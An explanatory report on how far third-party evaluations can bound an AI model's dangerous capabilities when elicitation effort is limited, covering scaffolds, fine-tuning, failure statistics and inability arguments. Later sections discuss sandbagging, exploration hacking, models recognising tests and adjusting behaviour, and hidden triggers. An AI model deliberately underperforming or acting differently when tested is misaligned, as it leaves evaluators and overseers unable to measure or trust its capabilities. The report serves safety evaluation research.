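# How far third-party evaluations bound what an AI model can do when elicitation effort is limited

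## What capability elicitation is and why its effort matters

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task, by means such as better instructions, added tools, more computation or further training. It is central to safety testing, where evaluators try to learn whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. A model's capability here means what people can get it to do on a kind of task, which can be far more than it tends to do without that effort. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, cites research that found gains from elicitation comparable to those from using five to twenty times more training computation.

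A test score depends on the testers as well as the model, and if the testers put in little effort, a capable model can look harmless. Outside evaluators have limited time, money, staff and access, while a state, a criminal group or the many users of a released model may keep trying for years. The main question is how much can be inferred from a model's failure on a test about what those others could get it to do.

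### Models, post-training and agents

A large language model is a program built around billions of learned numbers, called weights, which determine how it continues a piece of text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The resulting model has a lot of knowledge and skill but applies them erratically. Given an exam question, it may continue with a second question instead of an answer, because exam papers often list one question after another.

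Developers then carry out post-training, which is further training on good answers and on tasks with a scored outcome. It teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length before answering, use tools and refuse some requests. Refusals make capability harder to measure, because a model that declines a question about pathogens may or may not know the answer. Developers therefore sometimes give testers a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones.

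On its own, a model only produces text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a task description and a list of tools, and the model replies with, for example, a command to list the files on a computer. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. If the text grows too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold has to shorten it. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. Everything it learns about its surroundings comes through the scaffold, so a fault in the scaffold can easily be mistaken for a weakness in the model.

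### Who tests from outside, and who uses the results

Developers test their own models, and third-party evaluators are outside organizations that also test them. METR, an American nonprofit, is best known for measuring the length of the software and research tasks an agent can complete. Apollo Research, a British firm, focuses on deceptive behaviour in models. AISI is part of a UK government department and covers several kinds of risk. Its American counterpart was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and has stopped publishing its reports. Other evaluators specialize in one field, such as SecureBio in biology and Irregular in computer security.

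Most of these bodies test with the developers' permission. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before AISI regained access. Meanwhile, some access has become deeper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access.

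Third-party evaluation results inform decisions about release. In the system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited METR's testing as consistent with its own assessment of how far the models speed up its internal research. The results also affect safeguards, since many developers have promised stronger protections once a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Outside reviewers and developers can disagree about whether a model has reached one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

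Governments also use evaluators' judgements. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes the warning partly to his conversations with AISI, which had also briefed him by letter.

### Three ways to spend elicitation effort

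An evaluator can get better performance from a model by letting it compute for longer, improving its tools and instructions, or changing its weights through further training.

Inference is the computation a model does during a task, and the inference budget is the amount it may use, usually counted in tokens. A larger budget allows one long attempt, in which the agent explores and corrects its mistakes, or many shorter attempts, of which one may succeed. Some tasks can't be completed below a certain budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

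The cost of a single long run is modest. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's own runs, which allowed 1,000 turns, cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Evaluations become expensive because they need many runs. At AISI's average, ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost about $10,000 for one model in one scaffold, and comparing five scaffolds would cost five times as much. An ordinary API (application programming interface), which lets outsiders send text to a model on the developer's servers, provides enough access if the developer permits long runs and refusals do not cut them short.

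Improving an agent's tools, prompts and scaffolds takes mostly staff time. An evaluator may give the agent a command line or internet access, ask it to break a problem into steps, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The slow part comes afterwards, when someone has to read the records of failed runs, work out why each failed, fix what looks fixable and rerun the tasks. In its guide to testing for autonomous capabilities, METR called the work labour-intensive but hoped that a small, experienced team could reach a reasonable standard within a month. Staff must also build the tests. *Limitations*, a textbook chapter on evaluations, gives the example of seven AI research tasks on which the human comparison group spent more than 568 hours, not counting the time needed to design the tasks.

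Evaluators can also elicit a model's capabilities with only API access, but more access helps. For example, reading the model's full reasoning makes it much easier to find out why a run failed. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received that reasoning, a version of the model without guardrails, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. The evaluator collects examples of a task done well, or tasks that a program can grade, trains the model on them, and tests it on similar tasks it has not seen. This takes computing hardware, people who know how to train models, and suitable data, which is usually the hardest to get. Good worked examples of a dangerous task are scarce, and assembling them is hazardous. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that one helpful-only model can be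 prompted for many different tests, whereas capability-specific fine-tuning has to be redone for each dangerous task. Fine-tuning also requires the most access, either to the weights or to an interface through which the developer lets outsiders train the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to fine-tune a closed model, but someone who stole the weights would not.

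These kinds of effort interact, so money spent on one can be wasted without another. AISI's long runs relied on a compaction tool, which let the model keep track of a long history within the limited amount of text it can read at once. Without such a tool, extra tokens may help little because the agent forgets what it already tried. Time is also short, since evaluations are growing longer and more expensive while rapid release cycles leave less time to run them, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

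### Why successes and failures weigh differently

An evaluator who gets a model to complete a task has shown that the model can do it, but failure after limited effort is much weaker evidence that it can't. The model may lack the capability, or another evaluator with better tools might have quickly gotten it to succeed.

Tests of AI models have the same asymmetry. Suppose an agent has to find the cause of a software crash. It prints the log file, but the scaffold passes on only the first 100 lines to save space, and line 400 is the one that explains the crash. The agent guesses wrong. When an engineer raises the limit, the same model reads the line and fixes the fault. METR calls the first result a spurious failure, meaning that something fixable caused it, such as a faulty tool or a refusal, rather than a lack of ability.

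Repeating the test would not have helped. A thousand runs with the shortened log might well produce a thousand failures and a very narrow statistical margin around zero, and the estimate would still be badly wrong. More runs reduce only the error due to chance, and this error comes from a method that nobody tried. *Limitations* describes a real case in which GPT-4 seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft until researchers on a project called Voyager built a suitable scaffold around it, using only ordinary queries to the model.

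Successes also need checking. A model may have memorised the answer, guessed luckily or benefited from a grading error, and METR's guide warns that evaluators who treat real failures as spurious will overestimate what the model can do. One success in fifty attempts shows only that the model succeeds at a low rate, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep retrying but useless to one who gets a single chance. These doubts are few, and an evaluator can work through them by examining the successful run. After a failure, an evaluator can't check every possible explanation, because any method that nobody has tried yet might have worked.

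Failure to elicit a capability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. That evidence is stronger when evaluators have put in more effort and tried more varied methods, and strongest when they have investigated why the model failed and tried to fix the problem.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the elicitation gap

A lower bound on capability is a level that a model has been shown to reach, so a genuine success establishes one. An upper bound is a level that the evaluator argues the model does not exceed under stated conditions. It always needs an argument, because no single observation can establish it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats developers' own testing as only a lower bound, because a third party with a better scaffold, more computation or different intuitions about the model may exceed the developer's score. By the same reasoning, the third party's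 score is also only a lower bound, since someone else may exceed it.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance that an evaluator measured and the performance that more effort would reach. A little notation helps here. Let s be the measured score, and let S(e) be the best score that anyone could get from the model with effort e, where effort covers money, staff, skill and access together. S(e) never falls as e grows, because a richer actor can always use the cheaper method. If the evaluator spent e₀ and some other actor could spend e₁, which is more, then, leaving aside luck and grading errors,

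s ≤ S(e₀) ≤ S(e₁),

and the gap with respect to that actor is

S(e₁) − s = [S(e₁) − S(e₀)] + [S(e₀) − s].

The first bracket is the gain from the larger budget. The second is the gain the evaluator could have had at its own budget but missed, as with the shortened log. Of these quantities, the evaluator observes only s. AISI's study with Irregular gives the example of a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts at 2 million tokens but might succeed on 30% at 50 million, a gap of 25 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on whose effort one has in mind.

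The claim "this model cannot do X" is therefore much stronger than the claim "actors with this much effort cannot get this model to do X." The first covers every method, including those nobody has invented. No amount of testing can establish it directly, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour give no upper bound at all unless the model cooperates. The second is a claim about S(e₁) for a stated e₁, and evidence can support it given certain premises about the model and the testers. Burglary-resistant safes are rated in this second way, by how many minutes they resist a stated set of tools.

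Redwood Research calls work that supports the weaker claim "human-bounding elicitation" and treats it largely as a comparison of labour and skill. Its example is a test team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model and is more skilled on average. The team's failure is then some evidence of what such terrorists could do. But no team can serve as a proxy for the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps inventing better methods after the test ends.

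A statement of the weaker kind is only as useful as its description of the elicitation effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, holds that a capability claim which omits the elicitation conditions is a claim about one testing configuration. Naming the techniques is not quite enough, because a reader also needs to know whose efforts they match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy half marks on this point because the policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but did not connect them to what potential threat actors, the people or groups who might misuse the model, could do.

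The stated effort also becomes outdated, because a method that takes a specialist team a month this year may be free to download next year. Redwood Research suggests that as long as a model stays secure on its developer's servers, the developer can rerun the tests as methods improve and respond if the results worsen. Evaluators can still rerun the tests after the weights are public, but nobody can withdraw the model.

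## When a failed test supports an upper bound

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing at all. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) uses the name "inability argument" for this, as opposed to an argument that the model reliably refuses. An inability argument usually starts from a test that the model failed and ends with a prediction that other people won't get it to succeed either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, observe that developers' safety plans leave the step in between implicit. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

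1. Evaluators tried to get the model to do certain test tasks, and it failed.
2. The evaluators tried at least as hard, and as skilfully, as the actor of concern will.
3. The test tasks are no harder than the real task they stand for.
4. The model was not underperforming on purpose.
5. Neither the model nor the methods of elicitation will improve during the period the claim covers.
6. The failures were not just bad luck.
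7. Therefore, the actor will probably fail to get the model to do the real task.

If any of the five assumptions linking the test result to the conclusion is false, the model may still lack the ability, but the failed test gives little reason to think so. Doubts about the assumptions also add up. Someone who is 90% confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% confident that all five hold.

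### A team that stands in for the attacker

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer first chooses the measure, such as the number of company networks a criminal group could break into each month with the model's help. Since nobody can test that directly, the developer then builds a proxy task, such as a simulated network, that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it. Testers elicit the best performance they can on the proxy. Finally, someone extrapolates from the proxy to the original measure, in this case from failures on the simulated network to an estimate for real ones.

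In the elicitation step, a red team (people who play the attacker's part) stands in for the criminals, who are not available for testing. Redwood Research calls such a stand-in a "bounding adversary", meaning that it is at least as dangerous as whoever it replaces. If the red team is at least as able as the criminals and still fails, the criminals should fail too.

Redwood Research would judge whether a red team is as able as outsiders by comparing their labour and skill. This comparison may be too optimistic. A red team's average skill matters less than whether anyone on it thinks of the approach that works, and contractors hired and trained by one firm may all overlook the same thing. A much less skilled group of outsiders could succeed because one member knows an unusual tool. The inventor of a working method can also publish it for everyone to use.

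In the December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI described its risk evaluations as "a lower bound for potential risks", since further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more. METR did not consider its own result for o1 a good upper bound either, partly because it judged about 70% of the agent's failures likely to be spurious. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that a decision about safety needs an upper bound and asked what anyone was supposed to do without one.

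A METR evaluator who replied to the post argued that elicitation by default gives existence proofs and rarely if ever gives completeness proofs. One successful prompt shows that the model can do a task, but to prove that no prompt would succeed, testers would have to search the whole space of reasonable prompts, which is far too large. Testers who infer from failures that the model is incapable are assuming that they tried as hard as anyone feasibly could after release. The evaluator thought this was almost certainly untrue, because models get so little testing before release compared with how much they are used afterwards.

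The evaluator's remedy was to give testers an advantage over users, either a model without refusal training or the ability to do a small amount of fine-tuning. OpenAI had done something like this in its early biology tests, where the experts used models that did not refuse. But large advantages of this kind were rare, for practical and economic reasons. Barnett and Thiergart similarly recommend that evaluators be able to fine-tune the model while the public can reach it only through a monitored API.

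An advantage that testers have can make up for a smaller effort only if it removes the same obstacle that more effort would have removed. Testers who have a model without refusals don't need to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals), which could have taken an outsider weeks. But such a model doesn't help if the scaffold hides half of a log file. The testers also lose this advantage if the actor of concern has stolen the weights, because that actor can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model too.

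Even a team with every advantage can waste it. Let S(e) again be the best score that anyone could get from the model with effort e. If the evaluators' effort e₀ is at least as great as the actor's effort e₁, then S(e₁) ≤ S(e₀). But the evaluators did not measure S(e₀). They measured s, which is lower if they missed something, and so they need the stronger claim that

S(e₁) ≤ s.

Evaluators can test a proposed upper bound by asking a second team, working separately, to beat the first team's score. If the second team does so easily, the first team missed gains that were within reach, and its failure doesn't show what others would be unable to get the model to do. If the second team fails too, the case for the bound is stronger, though two teams with the same training may have overlooked the same methods.

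### Whether the test is as easy as the real thing

A bound on a proxy task is useful only if the model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one, a condition Barnett and Thiergart state explicitly. If the model can cause the harm without using the tested skill, it can fail the test and still be dangerous.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard the condition is to establish. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. It reasoned that this would require both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what the model is and the circumstances it is running in, and the stealth of a top human. Tests on proxy tasks indicated that Gemini lacked the required level of at least one of them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers doubted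 that severe harm requires great stealth. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software deployment sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

In both cases the damage came from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks, and nobody at either company was hiding anything. These were accidents, so they don't show that a model with harmful aims could have done the same thing deliberately. But Google DeepMind's argument relied on the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the two cases are quite strong evidence against that claim.

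Tests can also be harder than reality because of obstacles unrelated to the capability being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions agents that run into refusals, broken infrastructure or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. A human attacker would solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue, but an automated test may record a failure. The paper therefore favours human intervention when evaluators want to know the most an agent can achieve.

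Evaluators can compensate for much of the effect of limited elicitation by deliberately making the proxy easier than the real task. For example, if every known way of carrying out an attack requires finding a flaw in unfamiliar code, testers could give the model a short program, tell it that there is a flaw, and offer hints. A model that still can't find the flaw is unlikely to manage the full attack. However, models soon pass easy proxies while still being unable to do the real task, and the developer then has to build harder proxies or stop arguing that the model is incapable.

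Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify their proxies when the concern is human misuse, provided that the evaluators know the possible routes to harm as well as malicious actors do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify proxies when the concern is an AI system acting on its own, because it may find a route that no human would consider.

Several tests may also share one weakness. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks Google DeepMind's argument, lists "defeaters", or reasons why a safety case might fail. One is that the claims about stealth and situational awareness both rest on the same proxy-evaluation method, so a flaw in the method would weaken both. Another is that the human scores used for comparison were noisy, and on two of five tasks the comparison was reversed. According to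 the paper, many of these defeaters are fatal to an inability argument on its own, and its own safety case relies mainly on controls and other safeguards.

### Models that hold back and inputs that unlock

Human-bounding elicitation addresses the danger discussed so far, which comes from people who try harder or more cleverly than the testers. Redwood Research distinguishes it from "generalization-bounding elicitation", which bounds how dangerously a model might perform because something in its deployment inputs unlocks behaviour that the tests did not, even if nobody is trying to elicit it. For example, a model might do poorly on a hacking exercise that looks like an exam and much better when it encounters the same flaw in a real company's code.

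A red team cannot simulate a model whose performance may be suppressed during testing, because the uncertainty is about the model itself. Evaluators instead need a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the deployed one might. They usually try to produce it by training away whatever could be suppressing the model's performance.

The worst case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. More elicitation of the same sort will not expose the sandbagging, but an evaluator that draws distinctions the model cannot might.

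Testers can miss dangerous behaviour that only rare inputs trigger, whether or not the model is trying to hide it. Suppose that a fraction ε of inputs triggers the behaviour and that testers can send m queries. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) finds that their chance of hitting a trigger is at most about mε, even if they choose each query based on earlier answers. If one input in a million is a trigger, testers who send 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of finding one. And if the trigger depends on secret information, such as a password, no feasible amount of computation will let them tell a safe model from an unsafe one by its answers.

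Redwood Research replies to these results about what is possible by focusing on what is likely. It proposes that developers list the plausible ways a model might underperform and argue that training has removed them. The list might include sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating what a human would do. An aversion to harm would probably show up across many tasks, so mixing a few dangerous tasks into helpful-only training should remove it. But the same training might not change a model that held back only on the few tasks that mattered most.

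For that narrower kind of sandbagging, developers need other evidence. They can check whether the model can come up with sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails hard questions while passing easier ones. Redwood Research argues that if a model holds back on only a few tasks, the odd pattern of scores may reveal the sandbagging, while if it holds back on many, it works against all the engineers trying to make it better at them.

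This is a reasonable argument for skills with a predictable profile, such as ordinary programming. It is weaker for unusual skills, because nobody knows what score to expect. Redwood Research also thought that the models of the time could barely come up with a sandbagging strategy through reasoning, and developers can no longer rely on that. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* still listed as an open defeater the possibility that a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour. It rated this defeater high for the inability argument.

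Developers who cannot show that sandbagging is unlikely can try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous capability. This works only if the model holds back during training as well as in the test, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary ways. The training examples may be too few or too unlike the test, or the human demonstrations may be worse than what the model would do by itself. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model that learned to imitate the humans might lose a strategy that worked well for it.

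Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations. The model tries things, and training strengthens whatever scores well. But a model could avoid ever trying its best strategy, so that training never rewards it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Redwood Research thinks overseers could often counter it by telling the model which strategy to try, at least when they can think of the strategy themselves. To study whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities in practice, researchers have trained models to hide abilities on purpose.

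### Better methods and later models

Over a long enough period, the assumption that methods will not improve is false. Redwood Research accepts this and restricts its analysis to what it calls stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment do not change. A real deployment can then be treated as a series of short stationary periods, each beginning with a new evaluation.

The approach keeps the red team from falling behind attackers who depend on public research, because the red team can also read about any better scaffold that outsiders publish. It may still fall behind a state that develops methods in secret, and repeating the tests, however often, would not reveal this. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, uncertainty about what others will elicit is the best argument for restricting access to a model.

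An evaluation can be out of date before the model is released. thezvi's main complaint about the o1 system card was that OpenAI ran its risk evaluations on an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training finished. An OpenAI employee said publicly that this checkpoint followed instructions less well than the released model. METR also tested an earlier checkpoint. Even when the testing is good, a weaker version's failure gives little reassurance about a stronger one.

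A claim that a model can't do something should therefore come with an expiry date. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers asked how long its safety case was meant to remain valid. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company also treats other models developed before the next regular test as below it. The reviewers objected that situational awareness and some of the skills needed for stealth make a product more useful, so the company was working to strengthen abilities that the safety case relied on the model lacking. They wanted the safety case to specify what observation would invalidate it.

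Alert thresholds also depend on precursor abilities appearing before the dangerous ones, early enough to leave time to react. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers plan to watch for these precursors. If both kinds of ability arrive together, perhaps because they have a common cause, the warning comes too late. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the size of the gap or confirming that there is one.

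### Luck, and what repetition can settle

Chance is the one part of the argument that evaluators can handle with a formula. Suppose that a model in a fixed setup succeeds with probability p on each run and that the runs are independent. The probability that all n runs fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

After n failures, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which so unlucky a record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

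p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all five runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, so the result is compatible with a model that succeeds almost half the time. With 300 failed runs and no successes, the limit falls to about 1%. When the number of runs, n, is large, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1% |
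|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The last column shows how an evaluator can miss a capability that an attacker could use in the same model. If the true success rate is 1%, an evaluator who makes five runs will see no successes 95% of the time, while an attacker who makes 500 will succeed at least once more than 99% of the time, without better prompts or tools. At about $10 a run, the average in AISI and Irregular's study of hacking tasks, the 500 runs would cost about $5,000. That is worth paying only if the attacker can recognise a success and if failures don't hurt the attacker's chances, for instance by alerting the victim.

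Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that evaluators need 299 trials to keep the chance of missing a behavior that occurs in 1% of trials below 5%. They need about 3,000 trials if the rate is one in a thousand, and about 300,000 if it is one in a hundred thousand. Running that many short questions might be feasible, but 300,000 agent runs at $10 each would cost $3 million.

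Evaluators may be able to learn about rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest probability they observed rose predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. If something similar held for long agent tasks, evaluators could learn more from a small test. The forecasts still apply only to the kinds of queries the testers sampled.

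Kaur also warns against counting related trials as independent. Test questions often come in families built from the same template, and a model that fails one tends to fail the others. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 300 questions carry roughly as much information as 158 independent ones. The problem is worse for adaptive testing. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial would have to start from scratch, with a different person or a new random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices).

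Many dangerous tasks have several stages, and how tightly a record of failures bounds an agent's chance of completing one depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers split a task called "Implement paper" into four milestones and started the agent from a prepared position at each one. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra both failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, using a confidence level of 97.5%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that 1% limit for at least 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports the limit for only ten, because the agent can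 retry each stage until it passes.

Even these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which holds that an agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance from the evaluators' prepared position, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption, which fails if attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose 5% of attackers know a trick that gets the model through every stage, and the rest always fail. Evaluators who tested each of two stages with fresh attackers would see a 5% success rate at each and might multiply the two to get 0.25%. The true rate for the whole task would be 5%, twenty times higher.

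Each of these limits applies to only one method. Kaur stresses that a success rate describes the model, the elicitation procedure and the scoring rule together, so changing the procedure can change the rate even when the model stays the same. After 300 failures with one scaffold, an evaluator can say only that the model rarely succeeds with that scaffold.

Kaur offers a way to measure how much a failure with a given procedure is worth. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure succeeds on a model that has the dangerous capability, and q₀ the chance that it registers a success on one that does not. Each independent failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

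(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If a model with the capability passes the test with probability q₁ = 0.9, and a model without it passes with probability q₀ = 0.1, a single failure divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine. But if the scaffold cuts off the crucial line of a log file, even a very capable model would fail, so q₁ is close to zero. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, and even a thousand failures barely change the odds.

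To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed on them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell a strong procedure from a broken one. Even with it, the reference model may show its ability openly while the model under test conceals it. The measured q₁ is then too high, and the failed test is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

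### Making developers state their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers whose safety cases rely on evaluations to publish and justify each non-statistical assumption, leaving out anything that could give malicious actors ideas. Outside experts would review the assumptions and justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond its results on the specific tests, and regulators could halt its development, just as they could after a test that revealed danger. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

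Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified. In particular, they think it is unclear how anyone could show that testers had elicited the full abilities of a model acting autonomously. A regulator who applied their rule strictly would have to stop any high-risk project whose safety case depended on showing this. Barnett and Thiergart would presumably accept that outcome. A developer who did not accept it could rely on safeguards that work even if the model is capable, and would then have to justify those safeguards instead of the claim about elicitation.

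The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives some idea of what such scrutiny would involve. Six people worked on it about one day a week for three months, with little input from the company. The review was possible only because Google DeepMind had published its argument. The reviewers found that the safety case did not define severe harm or clearly describe the system, and that it gave little evidence for several claims. They could not tell from the published material whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research.

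## What outside evaluators are given and what they could conclude

Whether evaluators can meet the assumptions behind an inability argument depends largely on how much time, access and information developers give them. METR's reports usually describe the access it had and how confident it was afterwards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, beginning with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. The developer took part in 12 of them, and METR worked alone on the other three, which covered the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies provide access and tokens.

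Developers also publish other evaluators' results in their system cards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has sections on hacking tests by Irregular, AISI and AISI's American counterpart, then called CAISI, and on a sandbagging test by Apollo Research. Each section is about a page or less, which leaves little room to explain how hard the testers tried.

### METR's 2024 procedure

In 2024 METR published example guidelines for eliciting a model's capabilities. They were meant to help an evaluator estimate what a moderate amount of further work could get from a model, without doing all of that work first. The evaluator needs a development set of tasks to practise on and a separate test set for scoring. Otherwise the evaluator could tune the agent to the tasks used to score it.

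The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which at a minimum means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. The model also needs a scaffold that lets it reason step by step, use a command line and keep track of a long task. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

Next, the evaluator runs the agent on the development tasks, reads the failed runs and sorts the failures:

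- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A bug may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or explain how to do the task instead of doing it.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason incorrectly about a difficult technical concept.
- **Trade-offs** are easy to fix on one task, but the same fix may cause trouble on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, while an agent told to check less may make more mistakes elsewhere.

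The same kind of failure can be spurious or real. METR suggests that a bad habit is spurious if an attentive non-expert could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes a task is easier than it is may need only an extra line in its prompt. A model that errs in both directions probably can't judge difficulty, and no single line will fix that.

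The evaluator fixes every spurious failure on the development tasks and makes a good-faith effort to fix the others. This stage ends when the evaluator has dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new ones keep appearing.

The evaluator then moves to the test set and still corrects spurious failures there. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures count as failures. The evaluator can treat trade-offs as spurious and correct them, or work on them beforehand and count any that remain as failures.

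Several checks can reveal poor elicitation. Success rates should start near 100% on the easiest tasks and approach zero on the hardest, so a low rate on easy tasks is a warning sign. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the evaluator has tuned the agent too closely to the practice tasks. METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is reasonable. This test is a rough version of the positive control that Kaur wants evaluators to report.

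Finally, the evaluators write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, so they don't expect another team to beat their score by much. They also declare that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR wanted someone to check these declarations later, ideally by having another team try to improve the score and by comparing the projections with what agents went on to achieve.

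The first declaration covers the gap between the score that evaluators measured and the best score that someone else could reach. Its reliability depends on how much the evaluators know about elicitation, since a team that has never heard of a method can honestly declare that it knows of none. METR also classes a failure as real if better tools would fix it but would take a lot of labour to build, even though such a failure is not a limit of the model. A state with a hundred engineers might well build those tools. Even if evaluators follow the procedure perfectly, it therefore supports a claim about moderate effort and provides little evidence about what a determined state could do.

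METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the categories of failure behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only."

### o1-preview and o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, early examples of models trained to reason at length before answering. METR found that neither exceeded the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities." A METR evaluator later mentioned that a few days of human effort had substantially improved o1-preview's performance as an agent. If a few days' work helps that much, evaluators have little reason to think a few more days would achieve nothing. The evaluator also noted that after the model's release, people outside METR had substantially improved its coding with scaffolds such as AIDE.

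When METR estimated that about 70% of the full o1's failures were spurious, thezvi took this to mean that slight changes could make the model far more capable. The evaluator replied that METR's criteria for "spurious" were rather broad. In experiments with earlier models, only about half of the failures METR called spurious had been fixable with a little effort.

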